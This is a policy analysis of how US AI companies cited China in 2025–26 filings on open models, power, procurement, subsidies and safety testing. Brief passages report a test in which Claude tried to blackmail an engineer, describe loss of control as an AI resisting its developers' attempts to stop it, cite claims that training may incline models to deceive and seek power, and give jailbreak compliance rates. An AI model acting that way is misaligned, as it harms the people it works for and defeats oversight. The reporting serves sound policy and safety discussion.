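Chu presents this as worldwide use, but it covers only OpenRouter, and probably only part of that. The article seems to have added up only the models at the top of the ranking. The top five models account for 81.8 trillion of the Chinese tokens, and the two national totals leave out 66 trillion of the week's 172 trillion tokens. Many customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also buy directly from those companies. The figures show that Chinese models are popular with developers who choose among different companies' models, but they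 are weak evidence of who leads in AI use overall.

Price is a large part of the attraction of Chinese open models. Long (龙) describes in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* how companies increasingly send simple tasks to cheap models, including Chinese open ones, and save expensive models for difficult reasoning and important code. Anthropic's prices ranged from $5 to $50 per million tokens of output. A company with millions of routine requests has good reason to use a Chinese model, whatever it thinks of the Chinese government.

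Developers have therefore turned to Chinese models much as Meta predicted, but without the export controls that Meta said would cause the shift. Chinese companies released good models often and cheaply, while American companies chose to keep their best ones closed. Meta's evidence supports releasing more American models, and perhaps spending public money to train them, more than it supports the idea that regulation was the main threat.

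The download figures also cast doubt on Meta's claim that whoever supplies the most popular open models sets a lasting standard. Llama was the best-known open family in early 2024, and within about two years developers had largely moved to Qwen. They can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, so they could leave Qwen just as quickly. But companies that have adapted a model to their own data have more work to redo, and the Qwen team counts more than 300,000 models built on Qwen.

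## Electricity, data centres and government purchasing

When the companies asked for electricity, they argued more from how fast China can build than from the rules Chinese developers don't face. In OpenAI's filing, Lehane wrote that America needed new infrastructure to compete with China's "commandeered resources", so he wanted public money as well as faster permits.

### The power forecasts

Anthropic forecast in March 2025 that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. That is about six times the average power use of San Diego, which is about 0.8 gigawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Anthropic wanted a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, equal to about 4% of American generating capacity.

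Google cited a year-old projection by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that AI data centres' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide from 2024 to 2026. The projection gave little indication of how much power the United States needed.

Anthropic's forecast of five gigawatts looks high so far. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.04 gigawatts of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20–50%. The three largest sites together had only 2.8 gigawatts of computing equipment, and they serve three competing developers. But Anthropic was describing networked clusters, which can be in different places, and the forecast period has another year left.

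The forecasts for the whole industry look more accurate. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, or roughly 19 to 24 gigawatts with overheads, but its list is far from complete. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July, when the list covered just over 60 sites, they accounted for about 27% of the world's AI computing power. The worldwide total could easily be more than twice what Epoch AI has counted, which would be roughly consistent with Google's 40 gigawatts.

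Construction is also speeding up. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that companies would add more than 50 gigawatts of data centres worldwide in 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells the data behind the forecast. They report that the investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 gigawatts. However, they count more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses.

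The companies were therefore right that AI would need tens of gigawatts and that the grid would struggle. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that a study by the International Energy Agency (IEA) found power production and distribution were barely keeping up. Many developers have responded by planning their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres. Developers probably won't build all of them, but the plans show that a slow grid doesn't always stop a data centre. Relying on gas adds to emissions, though. The same group estimates that Anthropic's computing could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028.

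### OpenAI's plans for the grid

Lehane proposed a National Transmission Highway Act, modelled on the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, to expand power lines, fibre-optic cables and gas pipelines. He also wanted "AI Economic Zones" where governments would approve solar farms, wind farms and nuclear reactors faster. Projects there could skip some of the environmental reviews that federal law requires, perhaps through a national security waiver.

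He also wanted priority orders under the Defense Production Act. These can speed up a data centre project, but they don't increase the supply of transformers, so a town waiting for the same equipment would have to wait longer.

Lehane warned that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure and would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States did not move fast. He gave no evidence that investors were choosing between American projects and Chinese-backed ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or about 2% of the country's GDP, so the United States did not face the shortage of investment he warned of.

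### The "electron gap"

On 27 October 2025 Lehane (2025) wrote to OSTP again, mostly about electricity. He reported that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States had added 51. He called the difference the "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about twice what the United States added in 2024.

He also wrote that China's addition was more than half of global electricity growth and that the United States had contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". The 51 gigawatts are 12% of China's 429, although the wording suggests 12% of global growth. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* is clearer, calling the US addition "roughly one-eighth of China's increase".

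A bigger problem is that capacity measures the most a power plant can produce at one moment. The energy it delivers over a year also depends on how often it runs, and a solar farm produces nothing at night. About 277 of China's new gigawatts were solar and about 80 were wind. China's electricity consumption rose by roughly 630 terawatt-hours in 2024, equivalent to 70 gigawatts running around the clock. American consumption rose by about 2%, or the equivalent of 10 gigawatts. Both increases are much smaller when measured this way, but China's is still about seven times as large, so Lehane's choice of measure exaggerated the amounts more than the ratio.

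Warwick Powell points out in *The 100 GW Mirage* that data centres need power under all conditions. The United States could meet a target of 100 gigawatts with solar panels alone and still be unable to run a data centre overnight without batteries or other power plants.

Very little of China's new electricity goes to AI. The IEA estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1% of China's electricity in 2024, compared with more than 4% in the United States. Liang reports that China had only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026, but the count uses data from Epoch AI, which finds sites through satellite images and permits and may miss more of them in China than elsewhere. Chinese developers are mainly short of advanced chips, and building more power stations doesn't fix that shortage.

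Lehane's comparison is better evidence about what China could do later. Thirty gigawatts of data centres would equal about 5% of the average load on the American grid but only 2.5% of the load on China's, according to Epoch AI (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology who toured the country's AI hubs, told followers that people there "treated energy availability as a given". If Chinese companies get enough chips, they will probably have less trouble powering them than American companies do. This is a good reason to improve the American grid, but it doesn't show that electricity had put China ahead in AI by 2025.

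### Trump's order on data-centre permits

One of the executive orders Trump released with the July 2025 Action Plan granted much of what the companies had asked for on permits. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, as well as the power lines, turbines and chip factories they depend on. It told agencies to find or create exemptions from environmental review and to offer federal land for the projects. Anthropic had suggested using federal property, as had Joe Biden in a January 2025 order. Trump's order revoked Biden's.

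Trump also told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support these projects financially, which "could include loans and loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives, and offtake agreements". An offtake agreement is a promise to buy what a project produces. Lehane had listed nearly all of these forms of support, though he credited the administration with proposing them first. The order also tells agencies to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't by itself trigger an environmental review, which makes it easier for a project to get both aid and a fast permit.

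The order cites national security and economic prosperity but does not mention China. It could not give the companies everything they wanted, because states and local governments control many of the permits for power lines and only Congress could have passed a transmission act.

### Selling AI to the government

Lehane justified OpenAI's requests on government purchasing by writing that China was "progressing toward ambitious targets for AI adoption" in its public administration, security services and military. He gave no figures or source. Anthropic and Google also wanted agencies to buy AI faster, but they argued mainly that it would raise productivity and improve public services. Anthropic proposed identifying every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video, and adding AI where appropriate.

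Lehane's first request was a faster path through FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. He suggested several criteria for approval, including an outside attempt to break into the system and a top-20 ranking for the company's own model on a recognised test such as MMLU. The attempted break-in is a sensible test of security, but MMLU doesn't measure how well a model protects government data, and requiring a high score would favour companies like OpenAI over smaller suppliers.

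He also wanted faster facility clearances, which companies need for classified work and could take a year or longer to get. With clearances, OpenAI could train custom models on classified data for jobs such as analysing satellite images, and the government would pay for the computing. This is a reasonable case for public money, since no commercial customer would buy such a model.

China's adoption of AI is a weaker reason to speed up security reviews. If Chinese agencies use AI well, American ones may need to catch up, but the reviews exist partly to keep Chinese spies out of American systems. Lehane answered that there was no clear evidence that FedRAMP's longer process protected data any better. He was probably right that some of the delay was paperwork, and the government soon changed the process. By October he was praising a new version, FedRAMP 20X, for replacing paperwork with automated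 checks. He wanted the Defense Department to do the same and proposed a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centres for government AI built partly with private capital. Stargate is OpenAI's main data-centre programme.

The Defense Department had already begun buying from frontier companies. In June 2025 it gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military and administrative use, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts with the same limit. The department used a flexible type of agreement that Lehane had recommended in March and that avoids many of the usual purchasing rules. OpenAI's contract committed the department to spending only about $2 million at the start. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. The companies evidently cared more about becoming established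 suppliers than about immediate revenue. Anthropic later fell out with the department over how the military could use Claude.

### The dispute over a federal "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a technology conference that government involvement could lower the cost of financing chips and data centres and let companies like OpenAI take on more debt. She used the word "backstop", and when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout*.

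A government that guarantees a loan promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Lenders then charge less interest, because taxpayers have taken on the risk. On $100 billion of debt, a rate one percentage point lower saves the borrower $1 billion a year. OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years and expected to end 2025 with revenue at an annual rate of just over $20 billion, so it had a lot to gain from cheaper borrowing.

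Friar withdrew the word the same day, writing that it had "muddied the point". On 6 November David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI, and Altman said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories but had not sought any for its data centres. He wrote that if the company made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail", according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025).

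Altman's account fits the October letter, in which Lehane had asked for loan guarantees only for manufacturers, but it fits OpenAI's earlier documents less well. In March Lehane had written that data centres were expensive to build, and had supported government "offtake and guarantees" to bring in capital for AI infrastructure. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a September policy paper, called for loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, partly to reduce those companies' financing costs. That is close to what Friar described. OpenAI had clearly supported federal backing for purchases like its own, though Altman could reply that these were proposals for the whole industry and that the company had never applied for a guarantee itself.

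The administration's refusal was also narrower than it sounded. *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that officials said a backstop was not on the table. But Trump's July order had called for a programme that could include loan guarantees for data centres, and Sacks was ruling out a rescue after a company fails, which differs from a guarantee agreed in advance.

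### Public support for private investment

OpenAI kept asking for tax credits. In October Lehane had proposed extending a credit for chip factories, which covers 35% of eligible investment, to AI data centres, server production and grid equipment. OpenAI had announced $500 billion of spending on Stargate, so the credit could be worth $175 billion to the companies building it if all of that spending qualified. On 7 November Altman defended the request as "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", LexisNexis reported. Unlike a guarantee, a tax credit costs the government money even when the company succeeds.

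Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that taxpayers would carry the risk while executives and investors kept the gains. In a letter to the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she cited both of Lehane's submissions and suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the economy so that the government would have to rescue it. Her objection to the tax credit was accurate, but she overstated one of his requests. She wrote that OpenAI wanted Defense Production Act loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its data centres, when the October letter asked for this money for makers of materials and grid equipment.

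Andrew Leahey, a law professor at Drexel University, argued in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) that data centres already get generous tax breaks from states and towns. He would accept federal support if companies disclosed those deals, reported their energy use and repaid the money when promised jobs didn't appear.

The companies replied that the whole country would benefit. Altman wrote that rebuilding American industry, from turbines to steel, would help other businesses as well as his own. Lehane cited an internal OpenAI analysis in which the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP over three years. He also promised data centres that would use less power when the grid was under strain. In March 2026 Google signed a White House pledge meant to protect other electricity customers from the cost of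 data centres, as announced in *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Corio, 2026).

This reply works well for transformers and power lines, which others could still use if OpenAI went bankrupt. It works less well for a tax credit on data centres, which OpenAI and its partners were already building. A subsidy helps the United States compete with China only if it leads companies to build things they otherwise wouldn't have, and Lehane did not estimate how much extra they would build.

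## Presenting safety as national strength

Most of the companies cited China when they wanted fewer rules or more public support. Anthropic also cited it when asking for safety measures, such as government tests for dangerous abilities. Platformer compared the company to a dog owner "hiding a pill inside a spoonful of peanut butter", because Anthropic described the risks of AI in the language of national security to officials who disliked talk of safety. Those officials kept the government's testing programme under a new name. Within a year of Anthropic's filing, they declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

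### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic already tested its own models for dangerous abilities. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, models that reach certain levels of ability must have stronger safeguards. In its filing, Anthropic asked the government to run such tests too, with federal agencies able to assess any powerful model, "foreign or domestic", for "national security uses and misuses". The agencies would need experts in both AI and security, and classified computers to run the tests on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the AI Safety Institute, would design the tests with the military and the intelligence agencies.

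Anthropic's proposal included foreign models, which made it look more like intelligence gathering. Without them, it might have looked like regulation. Under its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the institute could test their models before release, when the companies could still fix them. But it could test a Chinese open model only after anyone could download it, and by then the institute could do little more than warn people.

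Anthropic similarly presented protecting model weights as a source of national strength. AI safety researchers worry about theft partly because a thief can strip out a model's safeguards, but Anthropic stressed that theft would defeat export controls. It asked for security standards for data centres used to train and run models, and for encryption that protects weights even while a chip is processing them. It also wanted AI companies and intelligence agencies to warn each other about threats.

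Amodei told Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, that protecting the best models for two years from theft by foreign states would be "quite challenging". He thought it possible with help from the government and the models themselves. Schneider replied that the government had failed to keep its own commerce secretary's emails safe.

Anthropic went furthest, writing that developers "should be required to test their systems" if there was evidence of critical national security risks. OpenAI had offered only voluntary cooperation. But Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, and it wanted the government to develop its own ability to test first. On the same page, it reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development.

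### The test of R1

Anthropic used DeepSeek's R1 as its main example of why the government needed to test models. The company wrote that R1 had answered "most biological weaponization questions", even when the testers made their malicious intent clear. Amodei had put it more strongly a month earlier, when he told Schneider that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out such information and had done worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested. The questions asked for information that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Both Amodei and the company added that R1 was not yet dangerous in this way.

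Anthropic's filing did not include the number of questions, a refusal rate or a comparison with Claude. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, supplied some figures in September 2025 in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), his written answers to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He described a test of R1-0528, the version DeepSeek released that May, on 24 expert-level questions that specialists had rated "concerning". R1-0528 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

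By Clark's figures, Claude refused only about half of the questions. It may have given vague or harmless answers to the other half, but Clark did not say so. He also did not correct Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan, who had written in the question he was answering that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests".

The difference between the companies' models is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 24 questions. Government testers using another method found a much larger difference. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites CAISI's finding that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

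Anthropic had good reason to keep the questions secret, but Clark also did not say how R1 compared with American open models such as Llama, or whether its answers were correct. Correctness matters because a wrong recipe is not much help to a terrorist. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests "do not provide strong evidence" that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, largely because they reveal only a limited amount.

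Refusals also matter less than knowledge in an open model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. On knowledge, Clark reported that the R1 models posed no "materially new" national security risks. The bigger worry is a later model that is both dangerous and free to download. A researcher who had led tests for dangerous abilities at OpenAI called this a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" in Lawfare, a national security publication. Anthropic therefore had good evidence that DeepSeek had done little to make its models refuse, but its evidence that models were becoming more dangerous came from Claude.

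### Amodei's argument for a lead

About a week after R1's release, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model made chip controls more important. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's cheap model performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older, which was roughly what that trend predicted. He argued that companies would spend such savings on training better models, and that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, which he expected in 2026 or 2027, would still take millions of chips.

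Amodei argued that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. He called this a bipolar world. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. In this unipolar world, they might use it to build still better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

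Soon after the essay, Amodei told Schneider that a lead would make AI safer, an argument the essay had not made. If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, neither would slow down, because AI has so much economic and military value. A country can stay ahead by speeding up, but that leaves less time to be careful. Chip controls widen the gap by holding back the rival instead, without reducing that time. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said, and suggested spending six months of that lead on making American systems safe. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

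In April, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that democracies with a clear lead could "spend" part of it on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. Researchers could then check a model for signs of deception, much as doctors use a brain scan to look for disease. Amodei thought effective chip controls could produce a lead of one or two years.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead

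The American lead was much shorter than that. Clark told Congress that R1 had temporarily cut it from 18 months to six, but did not explain how Anthropic measured it. Epoch AI's estimates for the period since 2023 never exceed 14 months. If American companies had a lead of seven or eight months and spent six of them on safety, they would be only a month or two ahead. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in *2028*, where it put the lead at "at least several months" and hoped that tighter controls and less distillation could extend it to 12 to 24 months.

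Even a two-year pause might not have given interpretability enough time. Amodei expected it to become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, which meant 2030 at the earliest. By his own forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, a two-year pause would have ended by 2029. But Anthropic had a more ambitious goal of detecting most problems by 2027, and partial progress would still help.

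Critics of racing reply that pursuing a lead uses up the time the lead is supposed to create, and Abiri fears that it also removes safeguards. Another article in Lawfare argued after R1's release that if the United States and China are neck and neck, they should "race less rather than more". Amodei concluded instead that parity would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". If each government could check that the other had slowed down, parity might make an agreement easier, since neither side would have a lead to give up. Without such checks, Amodei is probably right that parity would rule out a slowdown.

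Chip controls answer Abiri's objection better than a plan to build faster would, because they don't require American companies to hurry. However, they don't stop those companies from racing each other. If Anthropic alone spent six months on safety, OpenAI and Google could overtake it. Amodei told Schneider that a legislature can bring all Western companies, unlike Chinese ones, "under the same law". But he was not yet asking for a law that would make them wait. In April he wanted companies to disclose their safety practices and thought it was too early to require interpretability tests. Without a law that made them wait, companies could just as easily use a longer lead to work on new products.

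He also wanted to use the lead in two conflicting ways. In January he hoped the United States could make its lead last by using AI to build better AI, which means continuing development when progress is fastest. In April he wanted to pause at about the same point. A country with a long enough lead could do some of each, but it could not use the same month for both.

Most safety measures would take far less than six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If this is roughly right, the United States could have adopted those measures without losing its lead. In that case, Amodei conceded too much to opponents of safety laws when he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. His argument is most useful for a long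 delay, such as holding back a finished model until researchers understand it.

Talk of defeating China could also make a later agreement on safety harder to reach. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

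### OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI's proposal to remake the AI Safety Institute as a voluntary "front door" for companies also included testing foreign models. Lehane wanted the government to look for hidden back doors and "malign influence", and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. Anthropic was worried instead that a model would help any user who asked, which is a danger with American models too, so its argument gave the government more reason than OpenAI's did to examine the American companies submitting proposals.

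Google preferred technical standards that industry helps to develop and many countries adopt. It wanted the Commerce Department to promote such standards for frontier models through groups such as the International Organization for Standardization. Companies can use standards to learn how to test their models, but standards don't make careless companies do it. Liability can, because a company that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to look for problems first. Google also opposed liability, writing that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", as Platformer reported.

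The companies also made a joint case for safety through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Response* (2025) called for research on how to measure AI risks, voluntary government testing before and after release, and test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. It also urged American officials to work with foreign testing bodies, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute.

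The Forum did not mention China. It referred to foreign models only once, to say that more testing capacity would help the government understand how others could use them. In about two pages, it used the word "safety" more often than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did in their three filings combined. The companies could evidently ask the Trump administration for safety research without describing a rival, at least when they asked together and for nothing compulsory.

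### Risks without a foreign adversary

Anthropic lost little by presenting testing and security as sources of national strength, because both also protect against threats unrelated to China. A test of what a model knows about pathogens works the same way whether the person misusing the model is a Chinese agent or a lone American, and better data-centre security keeps out criminals as well as spies.

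Risks that involve no foreign adversary mostly disappeared from this argument. Anthropic's filing did not cover chatbots that harm vulnerable users, discrimination by AI systems, or the American government's use of AI against its own citizens. Anthropic did ask officials to track AI's effects on jobs and taxes, so the filing was not limited to foreign threats.

The largest omission was loss of control, the danger that an AI system will pursue aims its developers did not intend and resist their attempts to stop it. Anthropic came closest in the last item on a list of security measures, which suggested studying how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act with little supervision. Readers new to the subject could easily have thought this was about hackers. Yet when Schneider asked Amodei what he would say to DeepSeek, he urged its engineers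 to take seriously "these concerns about AI system autonomy". In April he wrote that the nature of AI training might incline models to deceive people and seek power.

He had reasons to leave this out of a letter to the White House. He thought the evidence was suggestive but too weak to persuade two competing superpowers to pause, whereas officials already understood biological weapons. But some members of Congress were willing to discuss it. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told the House committee on China in June 2025 that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient" because "we have to get safety right". Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* says that Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about a test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark said that safety testing might reduce such risks, but Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better".

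### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic had asked the administration to preserve the institute, which Platformer described in March as "currently being gutted". Lutnick kept model testing as the center's main work and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

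Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, much as Lehane had proposed, but did not shield companies from liability or state laws. He complained that people had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security". Anthropic's critics could have made the same complaint about its filing, so describing safety testing as a matter of national security did not remove the suspicion that it was regulation in disguise.

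Clark wrote in September that Anthropic was "very supportive" of CAISI's mandate to test adversaries' systems. He wanted Congress to make the centre permanent, since a commerce secretary with the power to rename it could also close it.

In the Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers. It neither required developers to take part nor adopted Anthropic's idea of making testing compulsory if the evidence warranted it. The plan also recommended recruiting AI experts to federal agencies and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen.

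The White House went further than Anthropic had asked in one area, proposing a research programme on interpretability, methods of controlling AI systems, and ways to make them harder to manipulate. This is some of the research that people worried about losing control of AI want most. The White House itself presented this safety work as a source of national strength, explaining in military terms that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

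In its response to the plan, Anthropic praised this research and CAISI's role, but wanted more on transparency. It argued that leading developers should have to report publicly on how they test their models and manage catastrophic risks, ideally under a single national standard. To argue that safeguards don't slow innovation, it cited its launch of Claude Opus 4 in May with stronger protections against weapons misuse, which it had added as a precaution. One launch is thin evidence, but it shows that Anthropic could add the safeguards and still release the model.

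### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. The day before, Clark had published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature". The essay was mainly about the fear of systems that their own makers don't fully understand, a fear Anthropic had left almost entirely out of its filing.

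Sacks's charge has some basis, because Anthropic had endorsed rules that it already followed and could afford more easily than a small company. But the main one, SB 53, applies to almost no start-ups. He also exaggerated Anthropic's role in the states, where legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills months before the company endorsed SB 53.

Amodei replied on 21 October with a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership. He said harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed to Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, its praise for the Action Plan and its decision to stop selling to companies under Chinese control. That decision cost Anthropic revenue, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than any wording in a filing. But Sacks had complained about fear and state laws, which a tough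 policy on China did not address.

Anthropic kept adjusting its language to suit the Trump administration. In December Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to maintain America's lead (Chhabra, 2025). Chhabra had himself worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council.

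### The conflict with the Defense Department

Anthropic had never offered the military unlimited use of Claude. Clark told the House committee in September 2025 that the company's usage policy required qualified people to be involved in some high-risk uses and banned others. He wrote that Anthropic took the same approach with Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, because human oversight was an important safeguard at the current stage of the technology. According to The Decoder, Amodei's central demand in a January 2026 essay was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

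That month Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. His department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, or to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for spying or sabotage.

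Amodei refused in a statement on 26 February, which he began by saying he believed in using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He also called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to security.

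The department also argued from competition with China. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told CBS News that the military had to be "prepared for what China is doing" and would not promise a company in writing to limit how it defended the country. It is reasonable to want elected governments, not companies, to decide how an army fights. Michael also said that existing law and policy already ruled out the uses Anthropic feared, but the law does not clearly prohibit all of them. American agencies can buy large amounts of personal data from brokers, for example, and AI makes that data much more revealing.

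On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI agreed to supply the department's classified networks, and Altman said the deal included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the terms were as close to Anthropic's as he suggested, the dispute was partly about who would enforce the limits and how much the administration trusted each company.

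Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under another law, reasoning that the possible financial harm to one company mattered less than the military's control over its technology during a conflict.

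Talking about national strength had helped Anthropic win government customers, but it did not protect the company when it refused one of them, and may have made the refusal harder to defend. In its March 2025 filing, Anthropic had urged the government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset". Officials who accept that description have a reason to want control of the asset, and the Defense Production Act exists for such cases.

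Amodei had changed his emphasis by June 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aeroplanes and called for compulsory testing by outside experts, with the government able to block a release. The tests would cover loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. He still wanted democracies to stay ahead of China and deny it advanced chips. But he also wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk, because he worried that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

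## Hearings, advertising and election spending

The companies wrote their filings for a few White House officials. They also took the China-competition argument to Congress and television, and some of their leaders and investors paid for election campaigns. Senators of both parties readily accepted that America was in a race with China. It is less clear whether voters accept the conclusion the companies drew from the race.

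### The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025

Less than eight weeks after the filings were due, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, argued against regulation by citing competition with China and the example of Europe. He said in his opening statement that "America has to beat China in the AI race", then offered a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

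Cruz asked each witness who was winning and by how much. Altman said American models were the best in the world, but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Smith said the race was close and would probably stay close. Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri thought Chinese language models were two to six months behind, and Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming put the American lead at about six months. Neither senator gave a source, but Epoch AI's later average of seven months is close to their estimates.

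Altman was calmer about DeepSeek than his company had been. When Cruz asked how important it was, Altman answered "Not a huge deal" and said he would worry more if DeepSeek's app looked likely to replace ChatGPT. In OpenAI's filing, Lehane had used R1 as his main evidence that the American lead was shrinking. Both men could be right, since an unsurprising model can still show that a race is close. But if R1 was unsurprising, it was also a weaker reason to change American law quickly.

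Altman (2025) wrote in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, that "an American-led version of AI" must prevail over an authoritarian one, but he did not name China. He was confident that AGI would arrive while Trump was president, and his main request was for more infrastructure.

Smith said the winner of the AI race would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts. He pointed out that 18% of the world's people live in China, 4% in the United States and 78% elsewhere. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, Smith (2025) warned that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised chips and data centres, as it had once subsidised Huawei's network equipment. He therefore wanted the government to drop the Diffusion Rule's numerical limits and keep its security standards.

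Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Altman whether adoption abroad was the right way to define the race. Altman said he wanted the whole world to use American technology, from chips to services like ChatGPT. He had a commercial interest in this definition. When he made a similar point to Schmitt, he admitted he was "talking my book a little bit".

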